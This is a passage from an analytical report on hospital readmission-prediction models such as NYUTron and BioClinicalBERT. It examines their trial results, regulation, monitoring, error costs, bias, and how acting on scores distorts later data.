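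A hospital could shorten the list by raising the cut-off, but it would miss more readmissions. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimates, a cut-off that catches half of the returning patients would flag about 5,000 people, with a precision of 33%, and miss about 1,640 readmissions instead of 579.

### The review of 100 readmissions

After the trial, physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. They compared the discharge note from the first stay with the admission note from the second. Two physicians judged each case, and a third settled any disagreement. They found that:

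- 61 of the readmissions were unplanned and 39 were planned
- 50 met Medicare's criteria for a penalty
- 27 were preventable, including three with *Clostridioides difficile*, a contagious bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital
- 12 of the 61 unplanned readmissions involved an adverse event or death, which the reviewers thought preventable in six cases.

The penalty figure can't literally apply to the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, because most of the cases came from departments that treat few of the patients it covers. Forty were from paediatrics and from obstetrics and gynaecology, and another 20 were from haematology and oncology. The reviewers probably applied a looser test, such as whether the return was unplanned and related to the first stay.

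If 27% of all the correct flags marked a preventable readmission, the share among all flags would be

0.206 × 0.27 = 0.056

or about one flag in 18. But the sample does not support that estimate well. The main text of the paper calls the 100 cases random, while the methods section says the group took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring cases from each of the five largest departments. That leaves out everyone in the middle and gives each department the same weight, however many readmissions it had. If the true preventable share of correct flags were 10%, it would take about 49 flags to find one preventable readmission. If it were 50%, it would take about 10.

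The planned readmissions had an average score of 82%, compared with 32% for the unplanned ones. A sample made up of extremes exaggerates such a gap, but some gap is plausible because discharge notes often record planned returns. A nurse who started with the highest scores would therefore make many of the first calls to patients who already have a date to come back.

It also means that the recall of 82.3% may overstate how well NYUTron detects unplanned readmissions. If 39% of all the readmissions it caught were planned, as in the sample, and it caught 95% of all planned readmissions, its recall for unplanned ones would be about 76%. The physicians did not review any of the 579 missed readmissions, so nobody knows how many were preventable.

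Jiang and colleagues also report that readmitted patients whose readmission NYUTron predicted were six times as likely to die in hospital as everyone admitted between February and May 2022, and stayed 2.9 days longer. People who return within a month are usually sicker than the average patient, so the difference doesn't show that NYUTron is particularly good at finding the most serious readmissions. A comparison with the readmissions it missed would have tested that.

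The judgements of preventability are also open to hindsight bias, because the reviewers knew that every patient had been readmitted. A discharge that looked reasonable at the time can look premature once the reviewer knows about the readmission. To reduce this bias, the group could have included patients who were not readmitted and asked reviewers to judge each discharge before learning the outcome.

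### What a trial without a control group cannot show

The trial had only one arm. NYUTron scored every discharge, and the study did not assign extra care to anyone. The trial therefore shows that the software works in a live hospital and that the model stayed accurate on new patients, but not whether flags would change what staff do or whether those changes would keep patients out of hospital.

Even if a readmission is preventable, a flag at discharge may come too late to prevent it. Avoiding a *C. difficile* infection, for example, depends largely on hygiene and the choice of antibiotics during the stay. A call a few days after discharge might catch the infection early, but the patient might still need to be readmitted.

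The paper calls the trial non-interventional, but the description of the system also includes an automatic email to the physician who signed the note. If these emails went out during the trial, some physicians may have acted on them. If they prevented a readmission, the prediction would count as a false alarm.

Jiang and colleagues write that the real test of their approach must be randomised controlled trials of care tied to the predictions. One design would be to score every patient but show staff only a random half of the flags. If 20.6% of flagged patients return without extra care, and the care prevents one in ten of those readmissions, a trial would need about 5,800 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NYU Langone had more than enough flagged patients in four months, but a small hospital would need to run the trial for years or join with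 other hospitals.

NYU Langone Health describes the tool as "currently in use" to predict readmission in its hospitals, on an undated page written soon after the paper appeared in 2023. The page gives no results for patients. It also says the researchers compared the model with six physicians in real time, but according to the paper, the physicians judged 20 old summaries.

### When the score arrives

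NYUTron's score may arrive after the patient has gone home. If doctors at NYU Langone wrote 40% of their discharge notes after the patient had left, as in the 2017 study of doctors' notes, about 5,200 of the 13,081 flags would have come too late to change the discharge plan. The actual share could be higher or lower, and doctors may also write a note and sign it later.

A flag that arrives after discharge can still prompt a phone call or an early clinic appointment. But Jiang and colleagues also propose using the score to avoid sending high-risk patients home too early, and for that the hospital needs it before discharge.

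A score computed at admission is less accurate than one computed at discharge because the notes contain less information. On notes from the second half of 2021, ClinicLLM had an AUROC of 0.736 with admission notes, compared with about 0.80 for NYUTron with discharge notes. Part of that gap may be because ClinicLLM had fewer labelled notes and its test included only new patients.

The lower AUROC would mean more false flags. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUROC of 0.787 would produce about 11,000 false flags in the trial's population at a recall of 82.3%, close to the actual 10,389. At the same recall, a model with an AUROC of 0.736 would produce about 13,400 false flags and flag 55% of all discharges, but staff would have the whole stay to arrange help at home.

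A hospital could score patients twice, using the admission note for early planning and the discharge note for follow-up calls. It would need to test the two scores together, because a patient flagged at either point adds to the workload.

### How physicians might misuse a score

Jiang and colleagues warn that physicians and administrators could rely too much on NYUTron's predictions because the tool fits smoothly into their work. The trial did not measure overreliance, because it recorded predictions and outcomes but not what physicians thought or did.

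In the trial, treating a missing flag as an all-clear would have been wrong for one unflagged patient in 28. That rate is low, but it amounts to 579 people, some of whom may have given their physician good reason to worry. The model has no access to a bedside conversation unless someone writes it down, and a worry recorded at the end of a long note comes after the first 512 tokens, where the model's input ends.

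The opposite mistake is to ignore the flags. Four out of five were false, so a physician who checks a few and finds nothing may stop checking them. Both mistakes can occur in the same hospital, and the average readmission rate would not show which was more common.

Some evidence from a different task suggests that clinicians don't always defer to software when their job is to review its output. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) discusses a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This result may not carry over to readmission scores, because a physician who gets an email about a patient who has already left has less time and less reason to review the case.

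To measure over-reliance directly, a hospital could ask physicians for their own estimates before showing them the score. It could then check how often they changed their estimates and whether the changes made them more or less accurate.

### Monitoring after launch

Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous supervision after launch, covering both drift in the model's accuracy and how people use its predictions. Tracking only a system-wide average can hide a failure at one site.

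Suppose one hospital accounts for 2% of the readmissions in a system like NYU Langone's. If performance there collapsed as it did at Hospital 4 in the ClinicLLM study, and the hospital's recall dropped from 82% to 45%, the level random flags would achieve, recall for the whole system would fall by only 0.7 percentage points. With about 820 readmissions a month, the system's monthly recall has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, so the drop would be too small to notice.

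Separate figures for each hospital would reveal the problem, but slowly, because outcomes take 30 days to arrive and a site with 60 readmissions in six months has a margin of error of about 10 points on its recall. In the meantime, the hospital can track measures that are available immediately, such as the share of patients flagged, the average score and the length of the notes. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that predictions have become worse.

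Follow-up calls that prevent readmissions make monitoring harder because they make the model look less accurate. If calls had prevented a fifth of the readmissions that NYUTron caught, the trial's precision would have been 16.5% instead of 20.6%, and its recall 79% instead of 82%. Retraining on these outcomes could also lower the scores of the patients whom the calls had helped. A hospital can avoid this by leaving a small random group of flagged patients on usual care and measuring accuracy in that group, if it is willing to withhold the calls from them.

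### Is the score a medical device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from that definition if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion is that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. A model that works on notes meets this criterion.

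The fourth criterion is harder to meet. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. A physician can reread the discharge note but cannot see how the model got from the note to a score of 0.31. Attention weights don't solve this, since they may have little to do with the prediction. On a strict reading, a BioClinicalBERT score on its own seems to fail this criterion.

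In practice the FDA may be more lenient. On January 6, 2026, it replaced its 2022 guidance. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* describes the new policy as more deregulatory, with enforcement discretion for certain prediction software, meaning that the agency chooses not to enforce some requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. How the FDA would treat a readmission score may depend on its use, since advising that a discharge be delayed is closer to a treatment decision than ranking patients on a nurse's call list.

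A clinician who properly reviews the basis for each score might notice and object to a spurious feature, such as "refills" or a template heading, if it repeatedly appeared as the reason for a high score. This review would not reveal poor calibration or a loss of accuracy at one hospital, because each explanation could look sensible on its own.

### Federal transparency rules and their repeal

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about that tool. These "source attributes" include who developed and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, which patients it is meant for, how well it performed in validation and how its developer will monitor it. *Nonalgorithmic* gives a readmission score as an example of a covered tool. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

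These requirements still apply in early December 2026, but they will end in a few weeks. On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, released a final rule called HTI-5. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the source attributes, the risk management requirement and the duty to keep both up to date. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on January 1, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

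According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the information was mainly useful to the hospital teams who buy tools and check their safety, not to clinicians at the bedside. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

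The objection is convincing for a model like BioClinicalBERT. A buyer who learned that its clinical pretraining used only intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital, up to 2012, would have good reason to ask for a local test. A buyer who saw that a precision of 80% came from a test set in which half the cases were readmissions could work out that precision on a ward would be much lower. The score alone shows neither fact. But the label would not have revealed a later collapse like the one at Hospital 4 unless the developer kept testing there.

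The rule applied to developers of certified record software, so it probably did not cover a model that a hospital built for itself, as NYU Langone did. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. But BioClinicalBERT is free to download and has no vendor to sign a contract, so a hospital that fine-tunes it would have to compile the information itself.

### The non-discrimination rule

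According to Nonalgorithmic, the non-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for many tools that the FDA does not review. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and applies to health providers that receive federal money. As issued in 2024, it requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify patient care decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. Both duties began in May 2025.

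A model that takes notes as input has no separate field for age or sex, but discharge summaries usually give both in their opening lines, so a hospital would have trouble arguing that its score doesn't use them. Models can also infer race from notes that never mention it, which a hospital could miss if it looked only for explicit inputs.

A hospital following the rule could detect unequal recall, where the software misses a larger share of returning patients in one group than in another, but only if it measured recall by group. The rule does not prescribe a metric or set an acceptable gap. Following it would not reveal unequal labels. If patients in one group more often return to a different hospital, or stay at home because they can't get care, the model would look fair in the hospital's own data.

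### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for triaging patients in emergency care, which could cover an admission score if staff use it to decide who is seen first. A readmission score would more likely qualify as a medical device, which is high-risk under the Act if an outside body must assess it before sale or use.

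The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check that the data are suitable for the intended patients, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after launch. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively and are aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output. A hospital that develops such a system and puts it into service under its own name can count as the provider.

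The check on training data should reveal the mismatch between Boston's intensive-care patients and patients on, say, a general ward in Lyon. Monitoring after launch could reveal drift if the provider reports results separately for each hospital. Of the rules discussed here, only the oversight requirement explicitly mentions over-reliance, but a warning in the instructions may do little to prevent it when physicians are busy.

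The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most of the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital should check the current text before planning around the original dates.

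## What errors do to care and to scarce resources

A wrong score affects a patient only if it changes what staff do. No published study seems to document a patient harmed by a readmission score from BioClinicalBERT or NYUTron, so one has to infer the harm from the models' errors and from what follow-up programmes offer. The documented evidence comes from simpler scores that hospitals have used to assign care.

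### What each error costs

Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California use a risk estimate to decide which patients get extra help after discharge. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes this Transitions Program, which began in 2016. Every morning at six, software estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned readmission or death within 30 days. If the risk is at least 25% on the day of discharge, a case manager phones the patient at home within two days, reviews the discharge instructions and arranges an appointment with the patient's own doctor. The case manager can also bring in a pharmacist or social worker, and keeps calling for a month.

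A patient with a risk of 24% gets only what the discharging physician arranges. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) reports that 63% of readmissions come from patients below the cut-off. Clinicians can add patients to the programme by hand, for instance if they know someone is homeless, but they did so for only 1.3% of low-risk discharges. It is therefore well documented that many readmitted patients missed out on the programme, but it is unknown whether it would have kept any particular one of them out of hospital.

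A false flag takes up staff time that another patient could have used. Kaiser's managers set the cut-offs to match the staff they had, and enrolled patients received between five and six contacts each. If NYU Langone had offered the same programme to everyone NYUTron flagged in its four-month trial, and 35.7% had enrolled, as at Kaiser, staff would have made about 220 contacts a day, roughly four-fifths of them with patients who were not going to be readmitted.

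False flags would take up far more resources if doctors used them, as Jiang and colleagues propose, to avoid discharging patients too early. Keeping every wrongly flagged patient for one extra day would have filled about 87 beds throughout the trial. At Kaiser, stays of medium- and high-risk patients instead became about 12 hours shorter after the programme began.

Poor calibration misleads staffing planners. At Hospital 4 in the ClinicLLM study, the scores probably averaged about 56%, but 14.4% of patients were readmitted. A manager who added up the scores of 1,000 patients would prepare for about 560 readmissions and see 144. If scores are too low, the hospital hires too few case managers, who must then turn patients away. Both examples are inferences, since Rahman's group did not use the scores for planning.

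### When a flag is worth acting on

Net benefit combines correct and false flags in one number. Vickers and Elkin proposed the method in 2006 under the name decision curve analysis. For *n* patients, with TP correct flags and FP false ones,

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

Here *t* is the risk at which intervening becomes worthwhile. A hospital that would call a patient with a 10% risk, but not one with a 9% risk, has a *t* of 10%. Of ten patients at that risk, one returns on average, so the hospital in effect accepts nine unnecessary calls for each useful one. The fraction t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so each false flag subtracts a ninth of what a correct one adds.

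In the NYU trial, TP/n was 0.092 and FP/n was 0.355. The table compares NYUTron's flags with calling everyone. Calling nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Risk at which intervening is worthwhile (t) | False flags accepted per correct one | NYUTron's flags | Calling everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.003 | −0.110 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.060 | −0.269 |

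A net benefit of 0.053 is equivalent to 53 correct flags per 1,000 discharges with no false ones. At a *t* of 20%, the equivalent falls to three correct flags. Using the list is better than calling everyone or no one when *t* lies between 3.6%, the readmission rate among unflagged patients, and 20.6%, the rate among flagged ones. The hospital should call everyone if calls are cheap enough to put *t* below 3.6%, and no one if they are expensive enough to put it above 20.6%.

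NYUTron's cut-off of 0.07 suits a cheap intervention, but a hospital with a costly one should choose a higher cut-off. Under the bell-curve assumption, a cut-off that flags half of the returning patients would have a net benefit of about 0.027 at a *t* of 20%, roughly eight times that of the original list.

A hospital that cares only about money can calculate *t*:

t = cost of the intervention / (share of readmissions it prevents × cost of a readmission)

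The average readmission cost in Jiang and Hensche is $16,300. At that cost, if a hypothetical phone call costs $30 and prevents 2% of readmissions, *t* is about 9%. If a hypothetical month-long programme costs $600 and prevents 10%, *t* is about 37%.

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give a formula for the total saving as a share of what the events would have cost without any intervention:

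saving = recall × (share prevented − (intervention cost / event cost) / precision)

With NYUTron's recall of 82.3% and precision of 20.6%, the phone call saves 0.9% of readmission costs. The programme prevents five times as many readmissions as the call but raises costs by 6.5%. Patients may still want the programme, since the calculation leaves out the value of their health.

Both formulas assume that every correctly flagged patient is equally likely to benefit, and the hospital has to know how likely that is.

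### What follow-up has achieved

Kaiser's programme is the largest test of follow-up based on a readmission score. Because it was not a randomised trial, Marafino and colleagues evaluated it with two other methods, using data from 1.5 million discharges between 2010 and 2018.

The paper first compared how readmissions changed among patients above and below the 25% cut-off when the programme began. The odds of readmission fell by 9% more in the group above. The paper translates this into a drop of 2.5 percentage points from 26.9%, or one readmission prevented for every 40 patients assigned. That seems to treat an odds ratio as a risk ratio, because 9% lower odds would reduce 26.9% by only about 1.8 points.

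The other method compares patients just above the cut-off with those just below. The two groups are nearly identical, except that only patients above the cut-off are assigned to the programme. The difference between them was 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.2), which is fairly convincing evidence of a real effect. The effect appeared even though staff enrolled only about a third of the assigned patients. Deaths within 30 days did not change overall, although they were slightly lower just above the cut-off.

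Randomised trials have been less encouraging. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* randomly assigned 840 patients in Singapore to usual care or to follow-up by a multidisciplinary team with an early clinic visit. All had a LACE score of at least 10 and two or more unscheduled readmissions in the previous 90 days. Patients who received the team's follow-up were more satisfied, but readmissions did not fall significantly.

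The TARGET-READ trial chose patients with the HOSPITAL score, which adds up points for a few facts in the record. *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions* describes how a nurse taught these patients about their care and checked their medicines before discharge, then phoned them 3 and 14 days later. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* reports that this did not reduce the combined rate of unplanned readmission or death, and that deaths alone showed a small but significant increase. The cause of that increase is not documented. It could be chance, since the trial compared several outcomes. Staff advised about 30% of the patients they followed to contact their doctor, and some of those visits could have led to admissions, which would hide any readmissions that the calls prevented.

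*Aiming to Improve Readmissions Through InteGrated Hospital Transitions (AIRTIGHT)* describes the design of a US trial whose result was closer to Kaiser's. According to Marafino and colleagues, the trial offered follow-up to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, and readmission risk was about 10% lower in the group assigned to follow-up. They also describe a trial in 32 general practices in Wales, where doctors who received risk scores could use them as they liked. Emergency admissions rose modestly, mostly among the patients at highest risk. Risk scores without a defined response can evidently increase hospital use.

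The care staff provide may matter more than how they choose patients. *Transitional care interventions reduce unplanned hospital readmissions in high-risk older adults* enrolled people aged 65 or over with at least one risk factor, without using a risk score. Patients who received nurse home visits and phone calls were 2.6 times less likely to have an unplanned readmission within 28 days. That estimate is imprecise because the study had only 222 people in four groups. *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (Baecker, Meyers and colleagues, 2020), an observational study of 26,128 patients, found that neither an early home visit nor a call in the first week was associated with fewer readmissions.

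Reviews of AI tools report larger effects. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* cites a 21% lower adjusted readmission rate with the commercial tool Jvion CORE, and a 25% drop in inpatient visits in another study, compared with baseline or usual rates. Comparisons with a baseline can make a programme look more effective than it is, because patients chosen at a time of heavy hospital use tend to need less care later even without intervention.

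The scores in these studies mostly used structured data. Kaiser's score is a logistic regression with five inputs, including a laboratory-based severity score, a score for other illnesses and the length of stay. None of the trials used BioClinicalBERT or NYUTron. A model that ranks patients better could at most direct the same calls to more of the patients who will be readmitted.

### Why the riskiest patients may not benefit most

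Someone with advanced heart failure may be readmitted whatever a case manager does, while someone at moderate risk may be readmitted only because of a medication mix-up. Steventon and Billings (2017), in *Preventing hospital readmissions*, call how much an intervention can change a patient's outcome "impactibility". In an example from Marafino and colleagues (2020), a programme lowers one patient's risk from 60% to 50% and another's from 30% to 10%. If the programme has one place left, the second patient should get it because their risk falls more, but a list sorted by risk ranks the first patient higher.

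The study estimated such differences from Kaiser's records with a causal forest. This method splits patients into many small groups of similar people, chosen so that the programme's apparent effect differs as much as possible between groups. Within each group, it measures the effect as the difference in readmission rates between patients with and without the programme. The estimated effect was largest at predicted risks of about 15 to 35% and shrank towards zero at higher risks.

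Some very ill patients seemed more likely to be readmitted if they were in the programme. The study cautions against calling this harm, because case managers tell patients which symptoms they should come back for, and some of these readmissions may have been necessary.

By these estimates, Kaiser's 25% cut-off prevented about 1,200 readmissions a year, one for every 33 patients assigned. Choosing about the same number of patients by expected benefit would have prevented 2,478, one for every 16. But no patient below the cut-off had been assigned to the programme, so the estimates for those patients are extrapolations. Choosing the patients with the largest estimated effects also favours those whose estimates are too high by chance, and the total of 2,478 is the sum of those same estimates.

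*Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Escobar, Flagg and colleagues, 2025) describes a later randomised test at Kaiser. Kaiser used a new model to find patients with a low risk but a high expected benefit, and randomly assigned 9,959 of them to the programme or to usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the programme group returned, against 8.2% of those with usual care, and the difference was not statistically significant.

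Taken at face value, those figures mean about one readmission prevented for every 200 patients. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval gives only about one in 64, far fewer than one in 16. The large gains predicted in 2020 did not appear, although the comparison is rough because the trial used a different model and included only low-risk patients, and case managers sometimes overrode the assignment.

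Escobar and colleagues also point to a fall in the ratio of observed to expected readmissions, from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it. The programme can't explain most of that fall. It reached about half of the patients and lowered their risk by perhaps 6%, which would reduce the ratio by only 3%. When Kaiser later offered the programme to everyone eligible, the ratio was 0.81.

The evidence that the riskiest patients benefit least is also only suggestive. For patients with a predicted risk above 45%, the 2021 Kaiser study found odds of readmission only 3% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 11% lower to 6% higher, which includes the 9% reduction found overall. The study also found no significant difference between patients just above and just below 45%, but this is a weak test because both groups were in the programme. High-risk patients were supposed to get many more calls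 than medium-risk patients, but they averaged 5.8 contacts, compared with 5.6 for medium-risk patients.

A risk score does not show who will benefit. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own new model in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, and it also applies to BioClinicalBERT's readmission scores.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

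The best-documented case of a score misdirecting care involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

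The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict the cost of care, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify for extra help. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The unequal access to the programme is documented, while any harm to the health of those left out is a reasonable inference.

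Readmission labels have the same basic flaw as cost labels, because they also record the use of care rather than the need for it. However, the averages in Obermeyer et al. suggest that hospital use may track illness better than cost does.

| Average per patient and year | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | +58% |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 | +12% |
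| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | −13% |
| Hospital stays | 0.09 | 0.13 | +44% |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | +84% |

Cost reflects little of the difference in illness, while hospital stays reflect much more of it. A plausible reason is that people can go without a clinic appointment more easily than without emergency treatment. Poor access to clinics might even cause readmissions. If so, a readmission model would give higher scores to patients with poor access, whereas the cost-based algorithm gave them lower scores.

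These are averages for all hospital stays at one institution, so they don't show what happens with readmissions. But they do show that one can't assume a bias of the same size, or even in the same direction. A hospital could repeat the test on BioClinicalBERT by comparing how ill Black and White patients are at the same score.

The analogy is stronger for how the predictions are used. Obermeyer and colleagues write that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. A readmission programme that prioritises patients by predicted risk rests on the same assumption, and Kaiser's results give reason to doubt it.

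### How acting on a score changes later data

When care prevents a predicted readmission, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Withholding care can instead make a prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model's AUROC goes up.

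The same can happen with readmissions. In the invented hospitals below, half the patients have a low score and half have a high score. At the start, 10% of the low-score group and 30% of the high-score group are readmitted, which gives an AUROC of 0.66.

| Care at the start | Change after the score arrives | Returns, low score | Returns, high score | New AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | Staff call high-score patients | 10% | 20% | 0.60 |
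| Calls to everyone | Staff stop calling low-score patients | 15% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Home visits to everyone | Staff stop visiting high-score patients as hopeless cases | 10% | 40% | 0.70 |

The AUROC falls by nearly the same amount at the first two hospitals, although readmissions fell at one and rose at the other. It rises only at the third, where the change did the most damage. Someone who saw only the AUROC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the useful one. The third hospital also shows a risk in judging impactibility, because the results would seem to confirm a mistaken belief that the sickest patients are beyond help.

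A useful model can also look poorly calibrated once staff act on its scores. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it, then either care did not change or the change did not affect the outcomes of the patients who received it. At the first hospital, patients with a score of 0.30 now return 20% of the time. The model appears to overestimate their risk because the calls are working.

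Kaiser's data show this pattern. After the programme was fully running, readmissions and deaths fell relative to the score's predictions among medium- and high-risk patients, but not among low-risk patients, who were not assigned to the programme. Without the low-risk group for comparison, an analyst could have mistaken the programme's benefit for a sign that the score was out of date.

Retraining on such data can undo the benefit. Suppose the first hospital calls everyone with a score above 0.25, and the calls cut the return rate among high-risk patients from 30% to 20%. A model retrained on the new outcomes scores these patients at 0.20, so the calls stop. The return rate rises to 30% again, and the next round of training puts similar patients back on the list. Unless it withholds calls from a random group, the hospital can avoid this only by recording which care each patient received and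 estimating the risk each would have without that care.

This harm is inferred, and no documented case involves BioClinicalBERT. The proofs also cover a simple situation where the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Real scores take many values, and doctors already treat only some patients, so a change in AUROC is harder to interpret than it is in the table.

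van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend tracking treatments and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. The best test, they argue, is to give the score to a random selection of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the others. For a readmission score, such a trial would have to count deaths as well as readmissions.
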